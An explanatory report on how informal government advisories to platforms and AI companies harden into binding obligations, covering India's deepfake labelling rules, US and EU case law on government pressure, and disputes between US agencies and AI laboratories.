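# How informal government advisories to platforms harden into binding AI obligations

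## What advisories are and how they become binding

Governments often tell online platforms and AI companies how to behave without passing a law. A ministry writes them a letter, a regulator publishes guidance, or officials and companies agree on a code or a public promise. Lawyers call such texts soft law. They state the conduct that someone in authority expects, but nobody can enforce them directly. Some of their norms later harden into binding rules, meaning rules that an authority makes under a legal power and whose breach has a legal consequence.

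India first advised platforms to label deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, and later made labelling AI-generated content a duty. In a letter to platforms on 1 March 2024, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) "advised" services that can generate deepfakes to label them or embed a permanent identifier in them, and requested a status report within 15 days. India had no labelling rule for AI-made video at the time, so a company that ignored the advice on labels broke no such rule. On 10 February 2026 the government amended its rules for platforms to require clear labels on lawful AI-generated content from 20 February. In July the minister Jitin Prasada told Parliament that platforms failing in their duties under the rules, which now include labelling,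 would lose their exemption from liability, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

### The instruments

An advisory is a written statement in which a ministry or regulator tells companies what it expects. It carries no penalty of its own. Several similar instruments differ in who issues them, under what power, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Under what power | What follows a breach |
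|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | A ministry or regulator | No special power; officials may write letters | Nothing under the advisory itself |
| Guidance letter | A regulator, to explain how it reads a law already in force | Its job of administering that law | Nothing under the letter, but the regulator may enforce the law behind it |
| Code of practice | An industry body, a regulator, or both; companies that formally accept it are its signatories | Usually the signatories' consent, sometimes at a statute's invitation | Usually criticism or departure from the code, unless a law gives the code a further role |
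| Negotiated commitment | A government and named companies | The companies' consent | Bad publicity and lost goodwill, unless another law makes the promise enforceable |
| Delegated legislation | The executive | A rule-making power that parliament has granted in a statute | A penalty, or the loss of a legal benefit |
| Statute | Parliament | The constitution | Whatever penalty or liability parliament has set |

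The 2026 labelling rules are delegated legislation, which MeitY made under section 87 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, according to the legal publisher Chambers (2026). That power has limits. In November 2026 the ministry was considering whether to withdraw immunity from platforms that use algorithms to rank or recommend content, a change that would need Parliament's approval, according to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*.

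A document's title does not always settle which row of the table it belongs in. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, the government described an advisory of December 2023 as "directing" platforms to align their terms of use with the existing rules. In its March 2024 letter, the ministry reminded platforms that breaches of the Act could lead to prosecution, which was true with or without the letter, and also asked for labels, which was new. A practical way to separate the two kinds of content is to ask which duties would remain if the ministry had never sent the letter.

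*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) reviews the literature on international affairs, where scholars have studied the choice between the two most closely, and explains that soft law takes less effort to agree on and leaves more room to adjust when the facts are uncertain. Much of this also applies to a ministry that sends platforms a letter about a new technology instead of making a rule. On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry, MeitY, sent a letter telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a letter that dropped this demand, as the newspaper Udayavani reported. If the demand had been in a rule, withdrawing it would have taken a formal amendment.

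The same ease worries some lawyers. Jan Klabbers, a critic whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss, argued that soft law can be a smokescreen that lets administrators exercise power at citizens' expense. A company may also feel it has little choice but to comply with a letter from the ministry that regulates it, whatever the letter's legal status.

The government still issues advisories regularly. In early December 2026, MeitY called on platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, along with the action taken and the alleged violation, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

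### Safe harbour and the companies it covers

Safe harbour is a platform's legal immunity for what its users post, which it keeps only while it meets set conditions. In India, section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives this immunity to intermediaries, which are services that receive, store or transmit other people's content. One of the conditions is due diligence, a set of duties the platform must perform.

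Suppose a user uploads a defamatory video and the person it depicts sues the platform. If the platform has met its due diligence duties and the other conditions for safe harbour, it can invoke that immunity and the claim against it fails. Otherwise, it must defend the claim on the merits. It might still win, since losing the immunity does not prove that it defamed anyone. A government can therefore make a labelling duty enforceable without setting a fine, because a platform that skips the label exposes itself to claims that other people bring under other laws.

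How serious that threat is depends on what the company does. A platform that hosts millions of strangers' posts would face a great deal of liability without its immunity, but a company that builds AI models and hosts nothing has much less to lose. It is also unclear whether such a company has safe harbour at all, because the immunity covers other people's content and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own. Indian members of parliament asked the government about this in July 2026. Prasada replied, in ANI's account, that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on "the nature of the service provided" and the functions it performs, which leaves the question to be argued for each service.

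Many of the largest firms both host content and build models. The replacement advisory of March 2024 went to eight large platforms. Business Today (2024) listed Google and YouTube among the recipients because of Gemini, Google's AI model, and Microsoft and LinkedIn because of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The ministry was therefore addressing model builders through platforms. The 2026 rules separate the duties more explicitly. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates (2026), services whose tools generate synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has made or altered) must block prohibited material and label the rest, while large social media platforms must have users declare such content, check the declarations and ensure the content is labelled.

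### Obligation, precision and delegation

For a judge, a text either binds a company or does not. For the official who drafts it, there are many shades in between, and a simple division into binding and non-binding hides them. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed a finer scale for international agreements, with three dimensions:

- Obligation is the degree to which a rule or commitment legally binds those it addresses.
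- Precision is the degree to which the text defines, without ambiguity, the conduct that it requires, allows or forbids.
- Delegation is the degree to which a third party, such as a court, has authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes about it and perhaps to make further rules.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the article's five authors, based their definition of hard and soft law on this scale. As Shaffer and Pollack quote it, hard law consists of "legally binding obligations that are precise", or that courts and regulations can make precise, and that delegate authority to interpret and implement them. Soft law begins once obligation, precision or delegation weakens. This definition is broader than the everyday one, in which soft law is a text nobody can enforce. A vague statute is soft in precision but still binding, and hardening as defined above always involves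 a rise in obligation.

How binding an agreement is, how precise it is, and how much authority it delegates can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding.

The scale needs one adjustment for use within a country. States that sign a treaty have no government above them, but a platform and a ministry are subject to the same courts. The ministry that wrote an advisory is one of the two sides, so it cannot count as the third party when it judges whether a platform has followed the advice.

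In an invented case, a ministry writes to video platforms: "We expect you to label AI-made video clearly, and to tell us within a month what you have done." A year later, it makes a rule under a statute: "A platform must display the words 'made with AI' throughout any video that software has mostly or wholly generated. A platform that fails to do so has no immunity for that video."

| Dimension | The advisory | The rule |
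|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low. The ministry recommends, and has used no law-making power. | High. Platforms must comply, and a breach removes a legal protection. |
| Precision | Low. "Clearly" could mean a caption, a watermark or a line in the description, and a retouched video may or may not count. | Fairly high. The words and their duration are certain, though people can still argue about "mostly". |
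| Delegation | Low. Platforms report to the ministry that wrote the letter. | High. When someone sues, a court decides whether the platform complied. |

The three scores rise together here only because the ministry rewrote everything at once. If it had put its original sentence into the rule unchanged, obligation and delegation would have risen but precision would not, and the courts would have had to work out the meaning of "clearly" case by case. Abbott and colleagues point out that American antitrust law works this way: the Sherman Act of 1890 broadly bans conspiracies in restraint of trade, and judges have made the ban more precise through their decisions. If the ministry had instead published forty pages of voluntary technical specifications, only precision would have risen. The advisory would not have hardened, because a platform could have ignored the specifications without legal consequences.

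A high score does not mean that companies obey, either. Abbott and colleagues left compliance out of their definition so that researchers could test whether more law produces more compliance. They also warn against assuming that precise rules constrain more than vague ones. For example, drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour may slow to 40 at a sign reading "drive slowly" but not slow down at all for a limit of 55.

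### Four routes to a legal consequence

A voluntary text can harden in four ways.

1. A ministry or parliament rewrites the text as a rule, in delegated legislation or in a statute.
2. The government makes obedience to the text a condition of immunity, so that a platform which ignores it loses safe harbour.
3. A regulator or court uses the text as a benchmark, judging whether a company has met an existing and usually broader duty by comparing its conduct with what the text recommends.
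4. A company's own promise becomes enforceable, because a contract, a law against deceiving consumers or a later statute gives it legal effect.

Rewriting an advisory as a rule is easy to confuse with making obedience to advisories a condition of immunity, because India's labelling duty is itself a condition of safe harbour. A rewritten advisory puts the duty to label in the rule, where anyone can read it before it takes effect. If obedience is the condition, the rule only requires platforms to follow whatever the ministry writes, including advisories it has not yet issued. MeitY has proposed a rule of this second type, covering its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice. An official said in August 2026 that the ministry might bring it into force separately from its other amendments, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*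 (2026).

Hardening by benchmark is harder to spot because the voluntary text stays the same while someone with authority uses it differently. International lawyers know this pattern. Christine Chinkin's classification, which Shaffer and Pollack reproduce, includes soft law that guides the interpretation of hard law and soft law that becomes a source of obligation through acquiescence and estoppel, the doctrine that stops parties from going back on a position they have taken. She adds that this may happen against the parties' original intentions. A company that signs a voluntary code to avoid regulation runs a similar risk.

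Contracts can also make a non-binding policy binding. Abbott and colleagues note that the World Bank's policies on environmental impact and the treatment of indigenous peoples become legally binding when the bank incorporates them in its loan agreements.

### Telling hardening from mere sequence

A rule that follows an advisory did not necessarily come from it. Both may be responses to the same scandal, or the rule may be an attempt to undo the advisory. Shaffer and Pollack argue that scholars have paid too little attention to this last possibility, and they list creating hard law to counter existing soft law among the ways states fight over rules. A parliament that disliked a ministry's letter could likewise legislate the opposite, and the dates alone would make this look like hardening. Three tests help distinguish hardening from these other cases.

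One test of whether an advisory influenced a later rule is whether its wording carried over. Shared words are better evidence when they are unusual. Any drafter might write "clearly labelled", but if "permanent unique metadata or identifier", the phrase in MeitY's March 2024 letter, appeared in a later rule, it would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Even then, both drafters may have copied from a third text, such as a technical standard or a foreign law. The test is also less useful for benchmarks and company promises, where the text stays the same and only its legal effect changes.

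Officials may also have referred back to the advisory when they made the rule, in an explanatory note, a consultation paper or a speech. Such references are direct evidence of a link, but officials have their own reasons for what they mention. A minister who wants a rule to look like a modest next step will stress the earlier letters, and a drafter may leave them out because legislation rarely cites correspondence.

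The hardest test is whether the rule would have come without the advisory. The answer depends on judging whether other pressures on the government would have been enough. For deepfakes in India, the courts were at least one serious source of such pressure. The Delhi High Court's *Chaitanya Rohilla versus Union of India* (2024) records an order of 21 November 2024 in which two judges, hearing petitions about deepfakes, gave the government a week to name the members of a committee on the subject. They told the committee to study foreign regulation, including the European Union's, hear from platforms and victims, and report within three months if possible.

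An order like that makes it more likely that India would have regulated deepfakes even if MeitY had never written to the platforms. But even if a rule was inevitable, its date and content were still open, and an advisory that had already specified a remedy, such as a label or an embedded identifier, may have determined what the rule required.

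## When an official request is already a command

An advisory can change what a company does long before it becomes a rule. If the ministry that sent it also issues the company's licences or buys its products, managers will read it with those powers in mind. Lawyers call it jawboning when officials informally pressure a private company to do what they want.

Most jawboning is ordinary politics. A minister who says in a speech that platforms ought to label deepfakes is trying to persuade them, and a platform that disagrees can carry on as before. If the minister instead tells a platform's lobbyist that a pending tax inquiry would go more smoothly once the labels appeared, the platform has to weigh labelling against the risk of a hostile inquiry, and the merits of labels hardly matter. This is coercion, because the official has tied a government penalty to the company's answer. Officials are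 seldom this explicit, so courts usually have to work out from a polite letter whether its recipient was free to refuse.

### The American test

In the United States, courts usually consider this question under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to restrict free speech. Officials who cannot ban a book may try to get a shop to stop selling it, as in the Supreme Court case Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission could not fine or prosecute anyone, but it sent notices to a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, listing titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. In the notices, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and reminded it that the commission could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The police also received the lists, and an officer usually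 visited the firm soon afterwards to ask what it had done. The firm withdrew the books.

Four publishers sued. The state replied that the commission only gave advice, which the wholesaler could ignore. The Court rejected this argument, eight to one. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard public officers' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court held that the notices amounted to censorship without the judicial supervision that a formal ban would need.

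The reminder about prosecution in those notices was accurate, but it still helped make them coercive. The Indian IT ministry's letter of March 2024 contained a similar reminder. Indian courts apply their own law, but the American case shows why a true statement about existing penalties can pressure a company when it accompanies a new request.

In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024), the pressure came from Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, the regulator of insurers and banks. Her department was investigating insurance policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, endorsed for its members. Some of the policies broke New York law. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them that her department would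 overlook other infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent insurers and banks guidance letters urging them to consider how dealing with the NRA might harm their reputations. Lloyd's and others cut their ties with the NRA.

The case reached the Supreme Court before any trial, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's allegations were true. On that footing they ruled for the NRA, nine to nought. Officials may criticise a group forcefully and urge others to shun it, the Court held, but they may not use the power of their office to punish or suppress its views. The justices drew on four factors that lower courts had developed:

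1. The first is word choice and tone, which can range from a suggestion to a demand.
2. The second is the official's regulatory authority. Vullo's department could investigate insurers and fine them, and the Court reasoned that a company feels less free to refuse an official with more direct power over it.
3. The third is whether the target perceived a threat. The NRA alleged that the chairman of Lockton, the broker that ran its insurance programme, said he had to drop the group for fear of losing his firm's licence.
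4. The fourth is whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's counted here, because a promise to overlook violations implies that a company which refuses can expect enforcement.

No single factor is decisive. The appeals court had applied the same four factors and ruled for Vullo because it judged the letters and the meeting separately and found each acceptable. The Supreme Court told it to read them together and ask whether a reasonable person would have understood the conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The NRA still gained little from its victory, because in July 2025 the appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was illegal.

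### Why Murthy settled so little

A month after Vullo, the Court decided Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the case closest to this report's subject. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued officials in the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They argued that the officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. A district judge ordered the officials to stop. An appeals court struck down nine of the order's ten prohibitions, narrowed the tenth and removed some agencies from the order. But it found that some officials had probably coerced the platforms or encouraged them so strongly that the platforms' decisions became the government's own.

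By six votes to three, the Supreme Court threw out what remained of the order without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the requirement that a person who sues must have suffered, or be about to suffer, an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. Three gaps in the evidence led Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wrote for the majority, to this conclusion:

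- The platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts. Some had tightened their rules on Covid-19 before the officials contacted them, so a plaintiff had to link a particular removal to a particular official.
- The plaintiffs wanted an order about the future, and a past removal did not prove that another was coming. The officials' contacts with the platforms about Covid-19 had largely died down by 2022.
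- An order against the officials might have changed nothing, because the platforms could have gone on enforcing their own policies.

The wholesaler in Bantam Books admitted that it withdrew the books to avoid trouble in court, so the publishers' injury was easy to trace. Large platforms, however, receive thousands of complaints and requests, and their moderators rarely record which one led to a decision. Dissenting in Murthy v. Missouri, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, argued that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to establish standing and that the White House had coerced Facebook.

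The majority left open whether any official had coerced a platform and whether strong encouragement without a threat can ever be unconstitutional. The case went back to the district court in Louisiana, where the judge allowed the plaintiffs to gather more evidence on standing. The government's position shifted in January 2025, when President Donald Trump, on his first day back in office, signed an order condemning the previous administration's contacts with platforms as censorship. In March 2026 the plaintiffs and the government settled through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. For ten years, it bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening large platforms with punishment over the plaintiffs' lawful posts. Because the parties settled, no court had to decide whether the earlier contacts were coercive. The decree does not bind the agencies that deal with AI laboratories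 about national security.

### Guidance in EU law

European Union judges, by contrast, have asked what legal effect an informal text has. Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, had a hand condition that was not on the country's list of occupational diseases, and he relied on European Commission recommendations that might have helped his claim for compensation. In Grimaldi (C-322/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that recommendations bind nobody and give individuals no rights to enforce in court. But it added that national judges must take them into consideration, especially where they help to interpret national laws that implement them or where they supplement binding EU rules. A company can therefore ignore a recommendation without breaking any law, but a judge may later use it to interpret a duty that does bind the company.

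The second case, FBF v ACPR (C-911/19, 2021), concerned European Banking Authority guidelines on how banks should design and oversee the products they sell to consumers. The guidelines were not binding, but national regulators had to make every effort to comply or explain why they would not. When the French regulator, ACPR, announced that it would comply, the banks' trade association, the FBF, argued before France's highest administrative court that the European authority had exceeded its powers. The Court of Justice held that nobody could ask it directly to annul the guidelines, because they were not binding, but that a national court could ask it whether they were valid. It reviewed them and found that the authority had stayed within its powers.

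The French banks got a ruling on the substance without having to prove that anyone had threatened them, which American plaintiffs cannot expect after Vullo and Murthy. This advantage depends on there being a text to review, because a telephone call from an official gives judges much less to examine. The Court of Justice decides whether an act is binding by its content, its context and the powers of the body that issued it, rather than by its title, so a command labelled as a recommendation can still be open to challenge.

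### Are threats ever a good way to regulate?

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, defended the use of informal warnings in *Agency Threats* (2011). Regulators can make rules or bring cases, but they can also warn an industry, in a letter or a speech, that they will act if it does not change. Wu argued that warnings suit industries in which a new technology or business model is changing conditions quickly. A rule written at that stage may rest on a wrong guess and be hard to repeal, while a regulator can drop a warning as soon as it proves mistaken. He thought regulators had much less excuse for avoiding formal procedure in a mature industry.

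*Against Jawboning* (2015), by law professor Derek Bambauer, examines government pressure on internet companies. Bambauer was most concerned with threats at or beyond the edge of an official's legal authority. He argued that platforms are easy to pressure because they earn almost nothing from any one user's post and can face considerable trouble for keeping it. When a platform gives in, the user may never learn that an official was involved, and no court reviews the demand because nobody has issued an order. Bambauer considered legal limits and greater transparency as remedies, and he wanted people to treat the practice as illegitimate.

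Wu and Bambauer mostly disagree about what a threat replaces. Wu compares it with a premature rule, and next to that, a warning that officials can withdraw looks better. Bambauer compares it with the limits on what officials may order at all, which a threat lets them escape. Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions about as well as any industry could. Bambauer's worry also applies, because much of the contact between governments and AI laboratories is confidential, and the public learns of a demand only if someone leaks it or a company refuses.

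### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused a demand from the US Defense Department in 2026, and the resulting lawsuits put an unusual amount of evidence on the public record. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used Claude under terms that barred its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

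The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February between the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let an adversary sabotage military systems. It would also stop the company from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Alternatively, Hegseth said, the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

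Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

All four factors point towards coercion. Hegseth delivered an ultimatum, named the penalties and had at least some power to impose them. Anthropic clearly took the threat seriously, since it estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Its refusal doesn't show otherwise, because a company can recognise a threat and decide to accept the consequences. The evidence of a threat is stronger here than in Vullo, where the justices had only allegations.

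The First Amendment test requires the threat to be aimed at speech, which is harder to show. Hegseth demanded a contract term, and a government may choose what it buys. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California order, accepted that the department was free to pick another supplier. She ruled for Anthropic on 27 August because she found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She pointed to Hegseth's post, which complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to a department memo that listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. She cited Vullo briefly, for the point that officials can violate the First Amendment by attacking a speaker's business relationships, and did not apply the four factors.

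A second court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), read the motive differently in Anthropic's separate challenge to a designation under another procurement law. It upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The judges wrote that the law's definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

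If the D.C. Circuit is right about the motive, Hegseth used a threat to obtain a contract term, which is coercion in the everyday sense but probably not the kind Vullo forbids. Lin's reading makes the measures look more like punishment than bargaining. She noted that, on the government's own argument, signing would not have spared Anthropic, because officials said they feared it might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. She also described the measures as a public example, which would presumably deter other AI companies and defence contractors.

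The dispute supports part of Wu's case, since a target that refuses can force the government into formal procedure and then into court. But the process was slow and costly. Within a month, Lin suspended the measures she was reviewing, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed the needs of a military at war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (order quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

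### The National Security Agency's reported request

Far less is public about a request that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking service, reportedly made to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause, but said it was unclear whether all of them had. On 8 December the NSA pushed back on these reports, saying it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026)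 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

In their own account, a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported these to the government, consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. They did not mention a request to pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

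That last point could be a polite refusal, which would suggest that the companies felt free to disagree, but it could equally be a general remark about research policy. The restrictions on access are also hard to interpret. They resemble part of what the NSA reportedly wanted, but a laboratory that had found a way to attack widely used encryption would have good reason to keep it quiet without official advice. The plaintiffs in Murthy failed partly because the platforms had their own reasons to act as they did.

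On the four factors, the evidence is thin:

- Nobody has published the words of the request, so its tone is unknown.
- The NSA does not license AI companies, which weighs against coercion. But it belongs to the Defense Department, which had tried to blacklist one of the two companies earlier in the year. VandeHei also reported that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models and sometimes slows them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", though he did not explain by what legal power.
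- Neither company has publicly described the request as a threat.
- No report mentions a penalty for refusing.

VandeHei compared the NSA's role to a "secret regulatory regime" but called the government's handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive. If his account is accurate, an AI company might reasonably fear that turning the agency down would delay its next model. That would be relevant under Vullo, but a court would also want some sign that the officials had used this power as leverage, or that the companies understood them to be doing so. Anthropic's history with the department is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the company's relations with the government had partly recovered by April. That month, the NSA began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

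Even proof of a threat might not be enough for a First Amendment claim. Publishing a paper on cryptography is a form of speech, but running a model to search for mathematical weaknesses is harder to classify. The two companies are the natural plaintiffs, but they have little reason to sue an agency they are working with. An outside cryptographer who wanted to read the unpublished results would have to show that the companies withheld them because of the NSA and not out of their own caution.

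## India turns its deepfake advisories into rules

The Indian government has turned some of its advice about deepfakes into rules. It began issuing the advice in November 2023, after a video spread online that put the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body. Policy Circle's *Why AI deepfakes regulation in India will fall short* credits that video with getting policymakers' attention.

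### The advisories of 2023 and 2024

Within days, the IT ministry, MeitY, advised large social media platforms to identify deepfakes and remove them within 36 hours of a report. In a second advisory in late December, it asked platforms to tell users clearly what content was prohibited. Both advisories mostly repeated duties already in the rules for intermediaries, so ignoring them added little risk for platforms.

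The law firm JSA, in *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), connects the letter of 1 March 2024 to a row over Google's Gemini, which had given an unflattering answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The ministry asked platforms to label deepfakes, submit status reports and get government permission for under-tested models. It also wanted them to warn users, through a consent pop-up, that such models could be wrong, and it wanted the identifiers in deepfakes to reveal who had first created them. It told platforms to make sure that their AI did not permit bias or threaten elections.

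Start-ups protested that the permission requirement could put them out of business and would favour large firms that could afford the paperwork. The junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms. This caused new confusion because the advisory contained no such exemption, and the privacy association IAPP noted doubts about whether a post on a minister's personal account could change an official document. Nobody had defined "under-tested" or "large" either.

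Chandrasekhar and the senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also confirmed that the advisory was not binding. They presented it as a way for companies to avoid legal action by consumers. JSA agreed that it was not binding, citing Indian court judgments on advisories in general, and questioned whether the ministry had the power to issue it. The rules allow MeitY to issue guidance and advisories to publishers, but it was unclear whether that covered advice to companies about AI models. The ministry's later conduct also suggests that its advisories are not binding. In 2026 it proposed making compliance with them a condition of safe harbour, which Amnesty International (2026) opposed. The change would be pointless if platforms already had to comply.

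The replacement letter of 15 March dropped the permission and the status reports. Companies could release an unreliable model as long as they labelled its output as possibly wrong, and the request to label deepfakes stayed. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, praised the retreat as agile and saw it as a turn towards self-regulation, though he expected the government to keep a "hammer" nearby. Labelling deepfakes remained advisory for the next year and a half.

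### The draft and the Grok dispute

On 22 October 2025 the ministry proposed amending *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* to make labelling compulsory on any service that lets users create or alter synthetic media. A visible label had to cover at least 10% of the picture, and an audible one had to fill the first 10% of a recording. On a 1,920 × 1,080 video, a full-width label would be at least 108 pixels high. A five-minute audio clip would open with a 30-second notice.

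The draft definition was also very broad, covering any information that software had created or altered so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". This could include an AI-written email or a retouched holiday photograph. WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with people who use video to document abuses, asked the ministry to narrow the draft. It also asked the ministry to drop a requirement that large platforms automatically check whether uploads were synthetic, because "AI detection is not an exact science".

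While the draft was pending, MeitY issued another advisory on 29 December 2025, telling platforms to review how they dealt with obscene and other unlawful content and warning of legal consequences if they failed to act. Users of X had also been asking Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress women in photographs. On 2 January 2026 the ministry ordered X to review Grok and report within 72 hours on what it had done, and warned that X could lose its safe harbour. Officials later said that X had promised to follow Indian law.

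The dispute showed the limits of the October draft. A label helps when the harm comes from deception, but it does nothing for a woman whose photograph Grok has undressed, since the image humiliates her even if every viewer knows it is fake. The final rules, which MeitY issued a month later, added a duty to stop users from making such images. According to WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), that duty was absent from the October draft, so the public could not comment on it. The removal deadlines also changed without consultation; the draft had left them at 36 hours for official orders and 24 hours for intimate images.

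### What the February 2026 rules require

The rules that MeitY issued on 10 February 2026 gave companies ten days to comply. They cover only audio, images and video that appear real and show a person or event in a way that "is, or is likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from" the real thing, in the wording reproduced in Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026). This includes a cloned voice or a realistic picture of a politician at a rally that never took place, but not an obvious cartoon or ordinary edits such as colour correction, subtitles or blurring a face. A chatbot's false written statement about a politician needs no label.

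Services that let users make synthetic media must put a prominent label on lawful material and, as far as technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier that points to the service. The ministry dropped the 10% requirement, so a label now only has to be prominent. In MeitY's *IT Act & Rules* (2026), a set of questions and answers about the amendments, the ministry also told these services not to offer users a way to remove the markings, such as a "remove watermark" button.

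Social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check their answers. Under the rules, such a platform fails in its due diligence if it knowingly permits or promotes unlawful synthetic media, or fails to act on it.

The new deadlines apply to unlawful content of every kind, whether or not AI made it:

- After a court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official, a platform has three hours to remove the content. It used to have 36. If the notice arrives at 11 a.m., the content must be gone by 2 p.m.
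- After a complaint about nudity, sexual images or impersonation, it has two hours instead of 24.
- For most other requests to remove prohibited content, it has 36 hours instead of 72.
- It must resolve general complaints within seven days instead of 15.

These deadlines were already binding when some newspapers described them as proposals in August 2026. The New Indian Express' *Govt proposes three-hour deadline for takedown of unlawful AI content* (2026) did so on 6 August, and the next day Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026) wrongly gave 36 hours as the current limit. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), by the news agency IANS, reported an official statement on 6 August that platforms "are now required" to act within three hours. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published in the official gazette on 26 February, also confirms the date of the rules, correcting legal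 references in the version issued on 10 February.

A platform that breaks the rules loses its safe harbour and, as the junior information minister L. Murugan told Parliament in August, may face prosecution under other laws, according to Prokerala's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026). Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries that do not select or modify what users send, so a platform might have feared losing its immunity if it filtered uploads. The rules now state that removing content to comply with them does not endanger that immunity. A platform therefore risks more by leaving a doubtful video up than by taking it down.

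The table compares the advisories with the final rules.

| Subject | What the advisories asked | What the 2026 rules require | What vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking deepfakes | March 2024: label them or embed a permanent identifier | A prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata | The choice between the two |
| Tracing | 1 March 2024: make the first creator identifiable | An identifier that points to the service used | The creator's identity in the marking, though platforms may disclose it to a victim |
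| Unlawful AI content | March 2024: make sure AI tools do not help users produce it | Automated or other technical measures to prevent it | Nothing |
| Obscene content | December 2025: review moderation and act against it | Measures to stop users generating it, and faster removal of intimate images | Nothing |
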